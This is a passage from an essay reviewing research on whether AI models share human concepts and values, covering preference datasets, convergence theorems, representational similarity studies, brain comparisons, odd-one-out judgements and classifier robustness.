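Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that if developers tried to avoid these differences by writing down what they want, they would still leave a lot open. He draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, which began with the Bible and classical texts. Its scholars noticed that readers understand each part of a text in light of what they think the whole means, then revise their idea of the whole as they read the parts.

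Rules also leave room for interpretation. A librarian who enforces "Be quiet" has to decide whether it covers a whispering tutor, a crying baby or someone shouting "Fire!" The rule doesn't specify which facts matter or how to weigh quiet against a library's other purposes.

Razeghi takes his evidence from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which examines two datasets that developers use to make models safer. In each, people had read pairs of responses to a prompt and picked the better one. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which response, if either, each principle favoured. For example, a principle about being helpful might favour "Take an aspirin", while one about referring people to experts favours "See a doctor".

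The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either all favoured the same response or favoured neither. Where they agreed on a response, people still picked the other one in 28.9% of cases in an Anthropic dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Anthropic largely let its annotators follow their own intuitions about harm and didn't ask them to apply these 21 principles. Some of their choices were probably careless, but others may reflect a consideration missing from the list, or may look arbitrary only because GPT-4o made a mistake.

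The conflicts also show which principles people prioritize. In Anthropic's dataset, people gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and low priority to protecting free speech, though no principle took priority in every conflict. To compare two such rankings, Buyl and colleagues calculated the percentage of principle pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings would score 0%, and unrelated ones about 50%.

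| Compared with people's overall choices | Anthropic's dataset | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People judging only which response is safer | Not collected | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, asking people a narrower question changed the ranking at least as much as asking a model instead of a person. So "what people prefer" depends partly on the question they are asked. The models' rankings differed more from the human ranking on Anthropic's dataset, where DeepSeek-V3's was about as close to it as a random ordering would be.

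*Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one choice can rest on several unrelated reasons. This makes it hard to infer people's principles from their choices, just as it is hard to infer a woman's values from what she eats for lunch. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) adds that different language models can find different principles in the same set of choices and can apply the same principle differently.

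A principle still rules out some readings. The librarian may hesitate over the tutor, but not over a brass band. Razeghi's argument is strongest where principles conflict or don't cover the case, and his remedy is fairly modest. He wants developers to record why one principle took priority, as judges do in their opinions, so that other people can object to the reasoning. They can't do that if the only record is a label saying that response A is better.

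### Whose values count as human

A record of reasons would also show whose reasons they were. Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western ones. She particularly objects to the assumption that developers can infer values from behaviour without knowing what the behaviour means to the people involved.

One of her examples is the Balinese cockfight, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied. Two owners may bet equal sums at even odds although one bird is plainly weaker, so the weaker bird's owner stakes a large part of a year's income on a bet he'll probably lose. An AI that inferred his values from his bets might conclude that he was bad at judging birds or enjoyed losing money. Geertz argued that the men were betting to show loyalty and save face. Anthropologists call an account that includes such meanings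 a thick description. A thin description leaves them out, so it would describe a wink only as the movement of an eyelid.

Schmer-Galunder admits that anthropologists developed much of their discipline in the service of colonial governments and often imposed their own categories on the people they studied. She thinks AI researchers are now making similar mistakes, and that the communities a system affects should have more authority over how it interprets them.

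An outsider can also learn an unfamiliar reading, as Geertz did with the cockfight. A language model that has read enough anthropology could probably explain the bets too. Deciding what the model should do with that understanding would be harder, because the fights were illegal and the bettors and the government disagreed about whether they should happen.

Researchers on value alignment have mostly not specified whose values an AI system should follow. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject. They found these by starting from four influential papers and collecting work that cited them. They report that 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values a system should follow, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

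These percentages are rough. At least two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed only 75% of the time about whether it defined values, which is not much better than chance when most papers don't. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses later work on accommodating many sets of values. But even with a fairly large error in the 91%, most papers would still not specify whose values they were about.

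Smart and colleagues quote an exception. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" states that its method matched GPT-3's behavior to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### Where human disagreement ends

Defenders of the original comparison can accept all of this and reply that people disagree only within limits. One household keeps its living room at 17 °C and another at 23 °C, but neither wants it at 90 °C. An AI that chose 90 °C would be wrong by everyone's standards, so people could agree it was wrong without settling whose standard was right.

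We have good reasons to expect such limits. People have much the same bodies, so heat, hunger and injury affect them in similar ways. Nearly all of them grew up depending on adults who fed them and taught them to speak. They also have to cooperate, and others would soon stop making agreements with someone whose idea of a promise was too eccentric. An AI system has none of this history, except through what people have written about it.

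The experiments on animal concepts give this reply some support. People fell into groups that shared a concept instead of each having a private one, and almost everyone agreed on many features. However, the participants all lived in the United States, so the experiments can't show how much human concepts vary across cultures.

A system could also end up outside the range of human readings by averaging them. Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, but none drive in the middle of the road, which is the average of the two. It is therefore only limited reassurance that a model's word associations lie near the human average.

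Staying within the range of human readings would not make a system safe either. Human readings of "justice" include those of people who defended slavery. Staying within that range can rule out some terrible outcomes, but a powerful system that adopted one faction's reading could still do great harm to everyone else.

### Whether a different reading could be a better one

If some human readings are that bad, a system that departed from them might improve on them. Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* that differences among people can also help, because each person's reading of the same observations may catch errors the others miss. When a town plans a new road, for instance, a parent may notice a dangerous crossing that an engineer overlooked, while a shopkeeper notices that customers will have nowhere to park. Takahashi therefore wants AI systems to help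 people with different readings understand one another without forcing them to agree.

Schmer-Galunder uses German forestry to warn against losing such variety. German foresters once replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees. Production rose, but without the undergrowth the soil deteriorated and the forests became more vulnerable to disease and storms, though the damage took generations to show.

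One could extend Takahashi's argument to a system that notices errors all of us make, though he doesn't claim that an AI's reading would be better than ours or that every reading is equally valid. Chess players have already learned new concepts from a program that plays better than any human. The extension works only if people can tell which of the system's departures from human readings are discoveries and which are mistakes.

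In the preference datasets, GPT-4o went against the agreed verdict of the 21 principles in less than 1% of cases, far less often than people did. But GPT-4o had also decided what each principle favoured, so it was mostly agreeing with itself, which researchers could easily mistake for better judgement than people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also followed the principles more often than people did, departing from them in about 9% and 16% of cases in Anthropic's dataset. These two models may have applied the principles more carefully than the annotators, or they may just interpret them as GPT-4o does. To find out, researchers would need judges who don't share the models' habits.

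Predictions can be checked against what happens. A new concept in chess or medicine is probably a good one if people who learn it win more games or cure more patients. Value judgments are harder to check. Suppose an AI concludes that fish suffer much more than most people believe and recommends closing a town's fishery. Biologists could test part of that claim by studying how injured fish behave, but no experiment could determine how much the suffering should count against the town's livelihood. People could see whether the AI's reasons convinced them, but a sufficiently persuasive system might convince them even if it was wrong. The townspeople and animal welfare campaigners might also hear the same reasons and reach different conclusions, and someone would still have to decide whose conclusion to act on.

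## Whether equal predictions imply equal concepts

People can check an AI system's predictions much more easily than its values, so it would be good news if predicting the same things as people required a system to use the same concepts. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under fairly general conditions, two learners who see the same data will come to make similar predictions. Their theorem leaves open which concepts the learners use.

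### When two learners come to predict alike

Blackwell and Dubins considered two learners who watch the same stream of observations and update by Bayes' theorem. The learners can start with very different probabilities, but they have to agree about what is possible, so neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks might happen. If P and Q are their probabilities, each learner is certain in advance that, as the data accumulate,

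the largest gap between P(E | data so far) and Q(E | data so far) → 0

where E can be any future event.

Suppose Ann and Ben watch someone flip a bent coin. Ann starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely, and Ben starts out as if he had thought the same and then seen eight heads in a row. After h heads in n flips, Ann's probability that the next flip will be heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), and Ben's is (h + 9)/(n + 10). Before the first flip, these are 50% and 90%. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, they are 60.0% and 60.3%. Their probabilities that the coin will come up heads more than 60% of the time in the long run still differ by about 8 percentage points, but more flips would shrink that gap too.

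If a learner gives a hypothesis zero probability, no data can raise it. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that agreement about what is possible is essentially necessary for predictions to converge. An AI system might consider hypotheses that no person has thought of, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Someone who thinks it likely that all emeralds are grue and someone who thinks it very unlikely may not agree until they see an emerald after time t.

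Even learners whose predictions agree from the start can have different concepts. Suppose Dan believes that a machine with an urn inside decides each flip. The urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". The machine draws a ball at random, shows that side of the coin, and puts the ball back along with another of the same kind. After h heads in n flips, the urn holds n + 2 balls, h + 1 of them marked "heads". So Dan's probability for heads on the next flip is always (h + 1)/(n + 2), the same as Ann's.

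Ann explains the flips by a fixed bias, while Dan explains them by an urn whose contents change after every flip. No sequence of flips could show which of them is right. But suppose someone forced the machine to show heads ten times in a row. Dan would expect more heads afterwards, because the urn would have gained ten "heads" balls, while Ann would learn nothing about the coin. Hidden variables can therefore differ even when predictions are equal, which is why Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents needs further conditions.

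### What exactly equal predictions guarantee

Ann can't look inside Dan's head and find the urn, but researchers can look inside a neural network. They have proved that if two networks from a large family make exactly the same predictions, part of their internals must also match. The family includes language models such as GPT-2 and many image classifiers.

Such a network turns each input x, such as a photograph or the text so far, into a list of numbers f(x). It also has a list g(y) for each possible output y, such as a label or the next word. To score an output, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives f(x)·g(y). The probability of each output is proportional to the exponential of its score:

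P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) ÷ (the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all outputs y′)

For example, suppose f(x) is (2, 1) for some photograph, and the lists for "cat", "dog" and "car" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The scores are 2, 1 and −3, so the network gives "cat" a probability of about 73%, "dog" 27% and "car" 0.5%.

Doubling the first entry of every f(x) and halving the first entry of every g(y) would leave all the scores unchanged. So would any other invertible linear map of the f lists, meaning a stretch, rotation or shear that one can undo, as long as the g lists change to compensate. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a proof that the f lists of two networks with exactly equal predictions can't differ in any other way. If each list has M entries, the argument goes like this:

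1. Pick one output y₀ for comparison. The logarithm of P(y | x) ÷ P(y₀ | x) is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Since the two networks make the same predictions, they agree on this number for every x and y.
3. Pick M outputs for which the lists g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions. This gives M equations, which are enough to work out f(x) from the other network's list for the same input.
4. The equations have the same coefficients for every x, so a single linear map turns all of one network's lists into the other's.

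The proof requires the network's lists for inputs and outputs to spread out over all M directions, which is called the diversity condition. If the third entry of every g(y) were zero, for instance, the third entry of f(x) could take any value without affecting the predictions. GPT-2 should meet the condition easily, because its vocabulary has about 50,000 word fragments, far more than the number of entries in each list.

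*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks that fail the diversity condition or have lists of different lengths. In those cases, the linear map connects only the parts of the lists that affect the predictions. The paper also identifies which properties two such networks must share. In some language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, so under suitable conditions a pattern like this holds in every network with the same predictions or in none of them. The same is true of a flat boundary that separates English text from text in other languages.

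Researchers often look for concepts in a network by searching for such boundaries, so this agreement is substantial. But the theorem covers only the last lists before the output, and networks can compute those lists in completely different ways. A network that tracked the coin's bias and one that tracked the balls in the urn could end up with matching lists. A linear map can also stretch some directions much more than others, so even if two networks make exactly equal predictions, a cat may be closer to a dog in one and closer to a fox in the other.

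### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained networks will almost never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions are good enough. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between the predictions is not enough. For any threshold above zero, some pair of networks has a KL divergence below it but f lists that are far from any linear match.

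Their construction is easiest to see with lists of two numbers, drawn as arrows on a clock face. Suppose a network sorts pictures into six kinds, with "car" at 12 o'clock, "truck" at 2, "ship" at 4, "plane" at 6, "horse" at 8 and "deer" at 10. Each label's arrow has length ρ, and each picture's arrow has length 1 and points at the correct label. To make a second network, we shuffle the labels around the clock and move the pictures with them. Each picture is still at the same angle to its own label, so the correct label has the same probability as before. But the labels nearest to "truck", which were "car" and "ship", may now be "horse" and "plane".

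If ρ is 3, the right label gets 68% and each of its two neighbours gets 15%, so comparing the networks' probabilities would reveal the difference. If ρ is 18, the right label gets 99.975%, and its two neighbours together come up about once in 4,000 guesses. KL divergence is then close to zero, because it weights each disagreement by its probability. The pictures' arrows stay the same as ρ grows, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. Such a map would keep opposite labels opposite, but "truck" and "horse" are on opposite sides of the clock in the first arrangement and adjacent in the second.

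When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of networks like this, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but linear similarity stayed at about 0.001 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

The two networks' predictions differ only on outcomes to which both assign very low probability. Similarly, Quine's novice and expert agree about every ordinary nickel but disagree about a doctored one. Concepts and predictions are therefore still somewhat connected, but the predictions that would reveal a conceptual difference may be too rare to show up in an average. This matters in practice because the usual training loss is also such an average. Nielsen and colleagues show that when each input has only one right label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss with very different f lists.

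The proof only establishes what can happen, so they also checked whether training produces anything similar. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, again with lists of two numbers. "Truck" always ended up next to "automobile", but its neighbor on the other side was "ship" in one run and "horse" in another. These two networks did about equally well on new photographs, with losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55.

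The KL divergence between these two networks' predictions was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The experiment therefore shows that equally good networks can arrange their categories differently, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Lists of two numbers also leave little room for ten categories, so some must be placed beside others they don't resemble. A network that used lists of hundreds of numbers could put trucks near both automobiles and ships without putting them near horses.

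In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points on a plane by their direction from the centre. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights at each layer width tested, from 16 to 256 units. The wider networks tended to have more similar predictions, by a stricter measure than KL divergence, and more similar f lists. Perhaps larger networks have an inductive bias towards the same arrangement, but a toy problem like this is weak evidence about large language models.

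### A stricter measure of agreement

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simpler measure does give a guarantee. The measure compares the two networks' scores before the exponential turns them into probabilities, so a disagreement about an unlikely label counts as much as one about a likely label. If the scores are close enough, the f lists must be close to a linear match.

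They also show that a small KL divergence forces the scores to be close if no output's probability falls below some minimum τ, because the squared distance between the scores is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. That multiplier is usually enormous. Suppose two language models each have 50,000 possible outputs and τ is one in a billion. With a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound would allow their scores to differ by about 185 on a typical output. But no two scores within either model could be more than about 21 apart, so the bound rules out nothing in this case.

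This matters when developers train a small network, the student, to copy the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. They usually do this by minimising the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. On both synthetic data and images, students trained to match the teacher's scores had f lists more like the teacher's than students trained on KL divergence did. They also kept more of the concepts that researchers could find in the teacher with a flat boundary, many of which the students trained on KL divergence lost. This is fairly direct evidence that a system can learn to predict as another does without learning all of its concepts, even when it trains on the other's predictions.

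### Pictures, captions and the Platonic representation hypothesis

None of these results shows how much the large networks in use have in common. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that such networks are becoming more alike as they improve. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato, who compared the things we perceive to shadows of ideal forms.

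To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. The two models' lists needn't have the same length or meaning, so one can't compare them entry by entry. But one can ask whether the models agree about which items are similar. The score works as follows:

1. For each picture, find the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly.
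2. For its caption, find the k other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
3. Count how many items appear in both sets and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all the pairs.

Suppose k is 10, and three of the ten pictures the vision model places nearest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions that are also among the ten the language model places nearest to the lighthouse's caption. The lighthouse then scores 0.3. It would score 1 if all ten matched, and about 0.01 if the lists were random. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models scored higher, and they took this as evidence of convergence.

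### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of entries in the list of numbers a network uses to represent each item. Many measures compare the overall layout of two sets of lists, and with only 1,024 items, long lists of random numbers will seem to have related layouts by chance. This chance score rises as the networks get wider.

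Depth also affects measured similarity. Researchers usually don't know which layer of one network to compare with which layer of the other, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. With more pairs to choose from, the best match would tend to be closer even if the deeper networks were no more alike.

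Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that a picture of a lighthouse might be paired with a caption about a frog. They repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many shuffled versions to see how high the score gets by chance. Roughly speaking, they set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions would exceed, and keep a perfect score at 1. For example, if this threshold is 0.5 and the real score is 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

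Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, similarity of overall layout rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 on one common measure. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. But the nearest-neighbour score barely changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. Two people might similarly agree that a mug and a glass are most like a cup, but disagree about how much closer the mug is.

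### What happens with more pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours may not be very near. If the collection has just a few cars, both models will probably list them as each other's neighbours. In a larger collection, the models may make different but reasonable choices, with a vision model picking cars photographed in the same pose and a language model picking captions about the same make of car.

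*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million pairs. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and with k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both lower scores are far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but they mean the models almost never choose the same close neighbours.

When k grew with the collection, staying at 1% of the total, agreement stayed about the same. For 15 million pairs, 1% is 150,000 neighbours, enough to hold a broad category such as cars or birds. This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Gröger and colleagues. Their ten neighbours were about 1% of 1,024, so they probably also found agreement about broad categories.

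Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a large collection does not by itself make every pair of models disagree. These pairs are more relevant to how two learners interpret shared data, because both members get the same pictures or the same text, while a vision model and a language model get different data about the same world. However, one of the language pairs was a smaller and a larger model from the same family, so its members had much more in common than their data.

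Captions also leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues had expected such differences in information to limit agreement. Koepke and colleagues therefore had another model write longer descriptions of pictures from 1,000 categories. Agreement improved with length up to about 100–250 words, then levelled off. The vision model and the language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that reflects mostly broad differences, but only 51–58% on one that takes account of the full ordering of distances. The gap could come from information that even long descriptions leave out, but Koepke and colleagues think the vision and language models mostly organise the details differently.

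They also tested whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models, some of them recent. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models showed less agreement than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two of the original measures of language ability.

### A dispute over the corrections

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that both critiques depend on how one measures agreement. They object to how Gröger and colleagues correct for selecting the best-matching pair of layers. Some layers score much higher by chance than others, and the correction subtracts roughly the highest chance score in the whole network, even if the best real match comes from a different layer. In one family of language models, the correction turned a strong tendency for agreement to rise with model size (0.68,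 where 1 is a perfect ranking by size) into a strong tendency for it to fall (−0.85).

When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance and prepared the data as in the original study, the corrected layout scores kept the direction of their trend in all four model families. They conclude that whether networks are converging in overall layout remains an open question. But two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend, and preparing the data in another standard way reversed the trends in a third family, for both layout and nearest neighbours. This seems a reason to distrust any claim about convergence that depends on a single method.

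Shi and colleagues' objection to Koepke and colleagues is milder. As a collection grows, the ten nearest neighbours get closer to the original item, so the score tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues say this accounts for at least part of the fall in the score. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about what the score tests, and they claim to have found agreement on broad categories but not on fine distinctions.

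Shi and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the disagreement about details is real. When the number of photographs rose from 256 to 16,384, the typical score for a vision model and a language model fell by about 90%. At the typical rates they report for other pairs, the score would have fallen by about 60% for two vision models and about 4% for two language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Agreement about details is therefore possible, at least between networks that share their data, architecture and objective.

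### From networks to human concepts

All these measurements compare models with other models. Two networks could give every item the same neighbours and still group things in ways no person would. The captions provide some indirect evidence about people, since people wrote them. A vision model trained on pictures without captions still groups many of the same things together as a model trained on human writing. This suggests that its broad categories are not very different from human ones, but researchers need to test people as well to compare the concepts properly.

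Agreement between two networks also doesn't settle what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but sometimes also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and occasionally occur in error, or it might represent anything that is a dog or a horse in bad light. Finding a second network with exactly the same pattern wouldn't show which is right. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. If a robot throws a stick whenever the state occurs, that is some reason to think the state represents dogs.

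Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reasonably cite the broad categories as support, since networks learned them from two very different kinds of data. But most of these networks use similar architectures, and people chose what to photograph and write about, so the convergent abstraction hypothesis explains the result almost as well.

Good predictions don't rule out a powerful AI having alien concepts. Low average loss doesn't guarantee that the AI shares our concepts, and the differences it fails to detect could matter in unusual situations. But the shuffled clock isn't evidence that training tends to produce such networks, because Nielsen and colleagues built it by hand as a demonstration. The disagreements that researchers have measured in large networks are mostly about which cars are most alike. Networks that agree about what a car is would probably seem far less alien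 than Yudkowsky expects.

People who think shared concepts leave values open can accept any of these findings, since none is about what a system pursues. Anyone who doubts there is a single human reading can point out that Wikipedia's captions reflect what its editors thought worth mentioning.

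## Whether more capable models come closer to human concepts

Researchers have compared models with people using brain recordings, similarity judgements, category ratings, puzzles and chess. The results bear on Olah's guess that models' concepts would get easier to recognise until about human level and more alien after that. But they are hard to combine because "more capable" can mean a higher test score, a larger network or longer training, and a model can improve in one of these ways without becoming more humanlike.

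### Image models and the visual brain

The best evidence for a turn like the one Olah expected comes from vision. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared image classifiers with the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain that responds to objects. Neuroscientists had recorded neurons there while monkeys looked at photographs. To score a classifier, a researcher shows it the same photographs and fits a weighted sum of its internal numbers to a neuron's responses to some of them. The score is how well that sum predicts the neuron's responses to the rest.

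These scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that level, the best classifiers explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above it, more accurate classifiers scored lower.

The same thing happened with a second set of recordings, in which monkeys looked at different spots within a picture. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of classifiers from a public library. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of the most accurate, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

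The third comparison used a game called ClickMe, in which people teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most telling parts of a photograph. The researchers mapped which pixels most affected each classifier's answer and compared these maps with maps of what people had highlighted. The closest match came from a network trained to resist tampered images, which captured about half of the variation in people's maps. The match dropped steeply among more accurate classifiers, some of which relied on backgrounds and watermarks that people had mostly ignored.

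Maps like these are a rough guide to concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) found that they did little to help real users understand a model in complicated cases, perhaps because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. A person and a classifier could both focus on a dog's head, the person for its shape and the classifier for the texture of its fur. Still, the maps and both sets of recordings agree, which makes the turn harder to dismiss.

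Classifiers don't seem to need to diverge from people to be accurate. In a method called Harmonization, developers train a classifier to give the right label and to base it on the regions people marked. Linsley and colleagues report that this made classifiers' decisions more like people's and improved their match with the monkey neurons. Fel, who worked on training of this kind, reports that accuracy rose as well. So classifiers could get the labels right in a more human way than they had learned through ordinary training.

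### What brings a model closer to the brain

Linsley and colleagues compared classifiers that differed in many ways at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, changed one thing at a time. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a Meta model that learns from images without labels, and compared them with recordings of people's brains as they looked at pictures. The score was the correlation between the activity the model predicted and the activity in the scanner, averaged over many small patches of the brain. Larger versions scored higher:

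| Version of DINOv3 | Adjustable weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

All these numbers are low partly because they average over patches that have little to do with vision. The main model reached 0.45 in the best patch.

Training made more difference than size, roughly tripling the main model's average score. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of training. The model first resembled the brain areas that handle early stages of vision, and needed far more data to resemble the prefrontal cortex, which matures late in people.

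Raugel and colleagues also trained three identical networks on ten million images each. They used everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. All three came to resemble the brain more as they trained, but the network trained on everyday photographs came closest. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis fairly well. Some of the resemblance came from training on natural images of any kind, and some depended on training on images of the kinds of things people see.

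The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In one, a fiftyfold increase in model size raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107, with the largest gain in higher-level brain areas. Linsley and colleagues looked at one visual region in monkeys, and found that neither size, architecture nor training data explained which of the more accurate classifiers matched the neurons. Perhaps more of the same training brings a model slightly closer to the brain, while the mixture of techniques that performs best on ImageNet moves models in a different direction.

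### Choosing the odd one out

Brain recordings can show that a model carries some of the same information as a brain, but they don't directly show how either would group things. Psychologists test how people group things by showing them pictures of three objects and asking them to pick the odd one out. The third object supplies a context for the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, the milk and the wine may go together instead.

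THINGS, a collection of these judgements, contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Those answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible trios. To get a vision model's answer, researchers compare the lists of numbers it produces for the three pictures, find the two most similar lists and count the remaining picture as the odd one out. They can also ask a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, directly.

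In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such answers from the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision, which could process images. From these answers they calculated 66 numbers for each of the 1,854 objects, chosen to predict which objects a model would group together. People could interpret many of these numbers, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. The numbers also matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

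This is good evidence that models can learn human ways of grouping objects without being trained on the task. We should expect them to learn some of these groupings, since people constantly write about tomatoes as food. The study provides little evidence about what happens as models improve, because both models were weak compared with those available a couple of years later.

### Retraining on human judgements

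Vision models trained with less language have more trouble matching human concepts. In November 2025, a team led by Lukas Muttenthaler published a paper in *Nature* on where such models differ from people and how to bring them closer. Two team members, Lampinen and Greff (2025), describe the work for Google DeepMind in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*.

People and models both pick the cake as the odd one out from a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake. Most people pick the starfish from a fox, a starfish and a cat, but most of the models picked the cat because they gave more weight to background colour and texture. A model that can tell hundreds of makes of car apart may still fail to capture what a car has in common with an aeroplane. Many kinds of vision model showed this pattern.

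They couldn't simply retrain a large model on THINGS, which uses only a few thousand images. A large model would memorise those and forget much of what it knew. They did it in three steps:

1. They froze a strong vision model and trained a small adapter on top of it to match the answers in THINGS. The model and its adapter became the teacher.
2. The teacher made millions of odd-one-out choices about a million other images. The team called the resulting collection AligNet.
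3. They retrained other vision models, the students, on AligNet.

The first step may be the most informative about whether models have human concepts. The adapter was linear, so it could stretch, shrink or mix the numbers the frozen model produced but couldn't add new information. Suppose a model describes each picture by one number for how mammal-like the animal is and another for the background. It gives the fox (1, 3), the starfish (0, 3) and the cat (1, 0). The fox is 1 away from the starfish and 3 away from the cat, so the cat is the odd one out. If an adapter shrinks the background number to a tenth, the fox is 0.3 from the cat and 1 from the starfish, so the starfish becomes the odd one out. To the extent that an adapter works, the model already had the distinctions people use but weighted them wrongly.

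After retraining, the students' judgements matched people's substantially more often, including on a new set of judgements and on a task that involves arranging many pictures by similarity. Their representations of two dogs moved closer together, and those of an owl and a truck moved further apart. The students were also less certain about the trios that people took longer to judge. They improved at ordinary tasks too, such as learning a new category from a single picture and handling unfamiliar kinds of image.

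The gains on ordinary tasks agree with what Fel found, and they are evidence against the idea that a vision model must become less humanlike to improve. But the student models learned from a teacher model's imitation of human judgements, so their training could not correct any errors in that imitation. And a model that sorts photographs as people do could still differ from them about cases no photograph shows, such as whether an emulated brain is a person.

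### Classifiers that look at several resolutions

Another way to make a classifier more like a person is to change how it takes in a picture. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) drew on the eye, which makes constant small movements and sees most of a scene only coarsely. Their classifier receives several copies of each picture at once, from sharp to very blurred, with small random shifts and noise. It also makes predictions from several of its layers and combines them so that no single one dominates.

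Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed their classifier to resist tampering that people can't see. Faint patterns tend to disappear when a picture is shrunk, so an attacker who has to fool the classifier on copies of different sizes must change the large shapes too. When the researchers altered pictures to push the classifier towards another label, the changes began to look like the thing the label named. The classifier's remaining mistakes therefore seemed sensible, since a person might also hesitate over a cat partly redrawn as a lorry.

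The result was weaker than it first appeared. The classifier had kept about 48% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut this to 14% with attacks designed for this classifier. They found that its random noise and its way of combining guesses had made it harder for attackers to work out which changes to an image would fool it. So the sensible-looking mistakes were probably, in part, just the ones that standard attacks could find.

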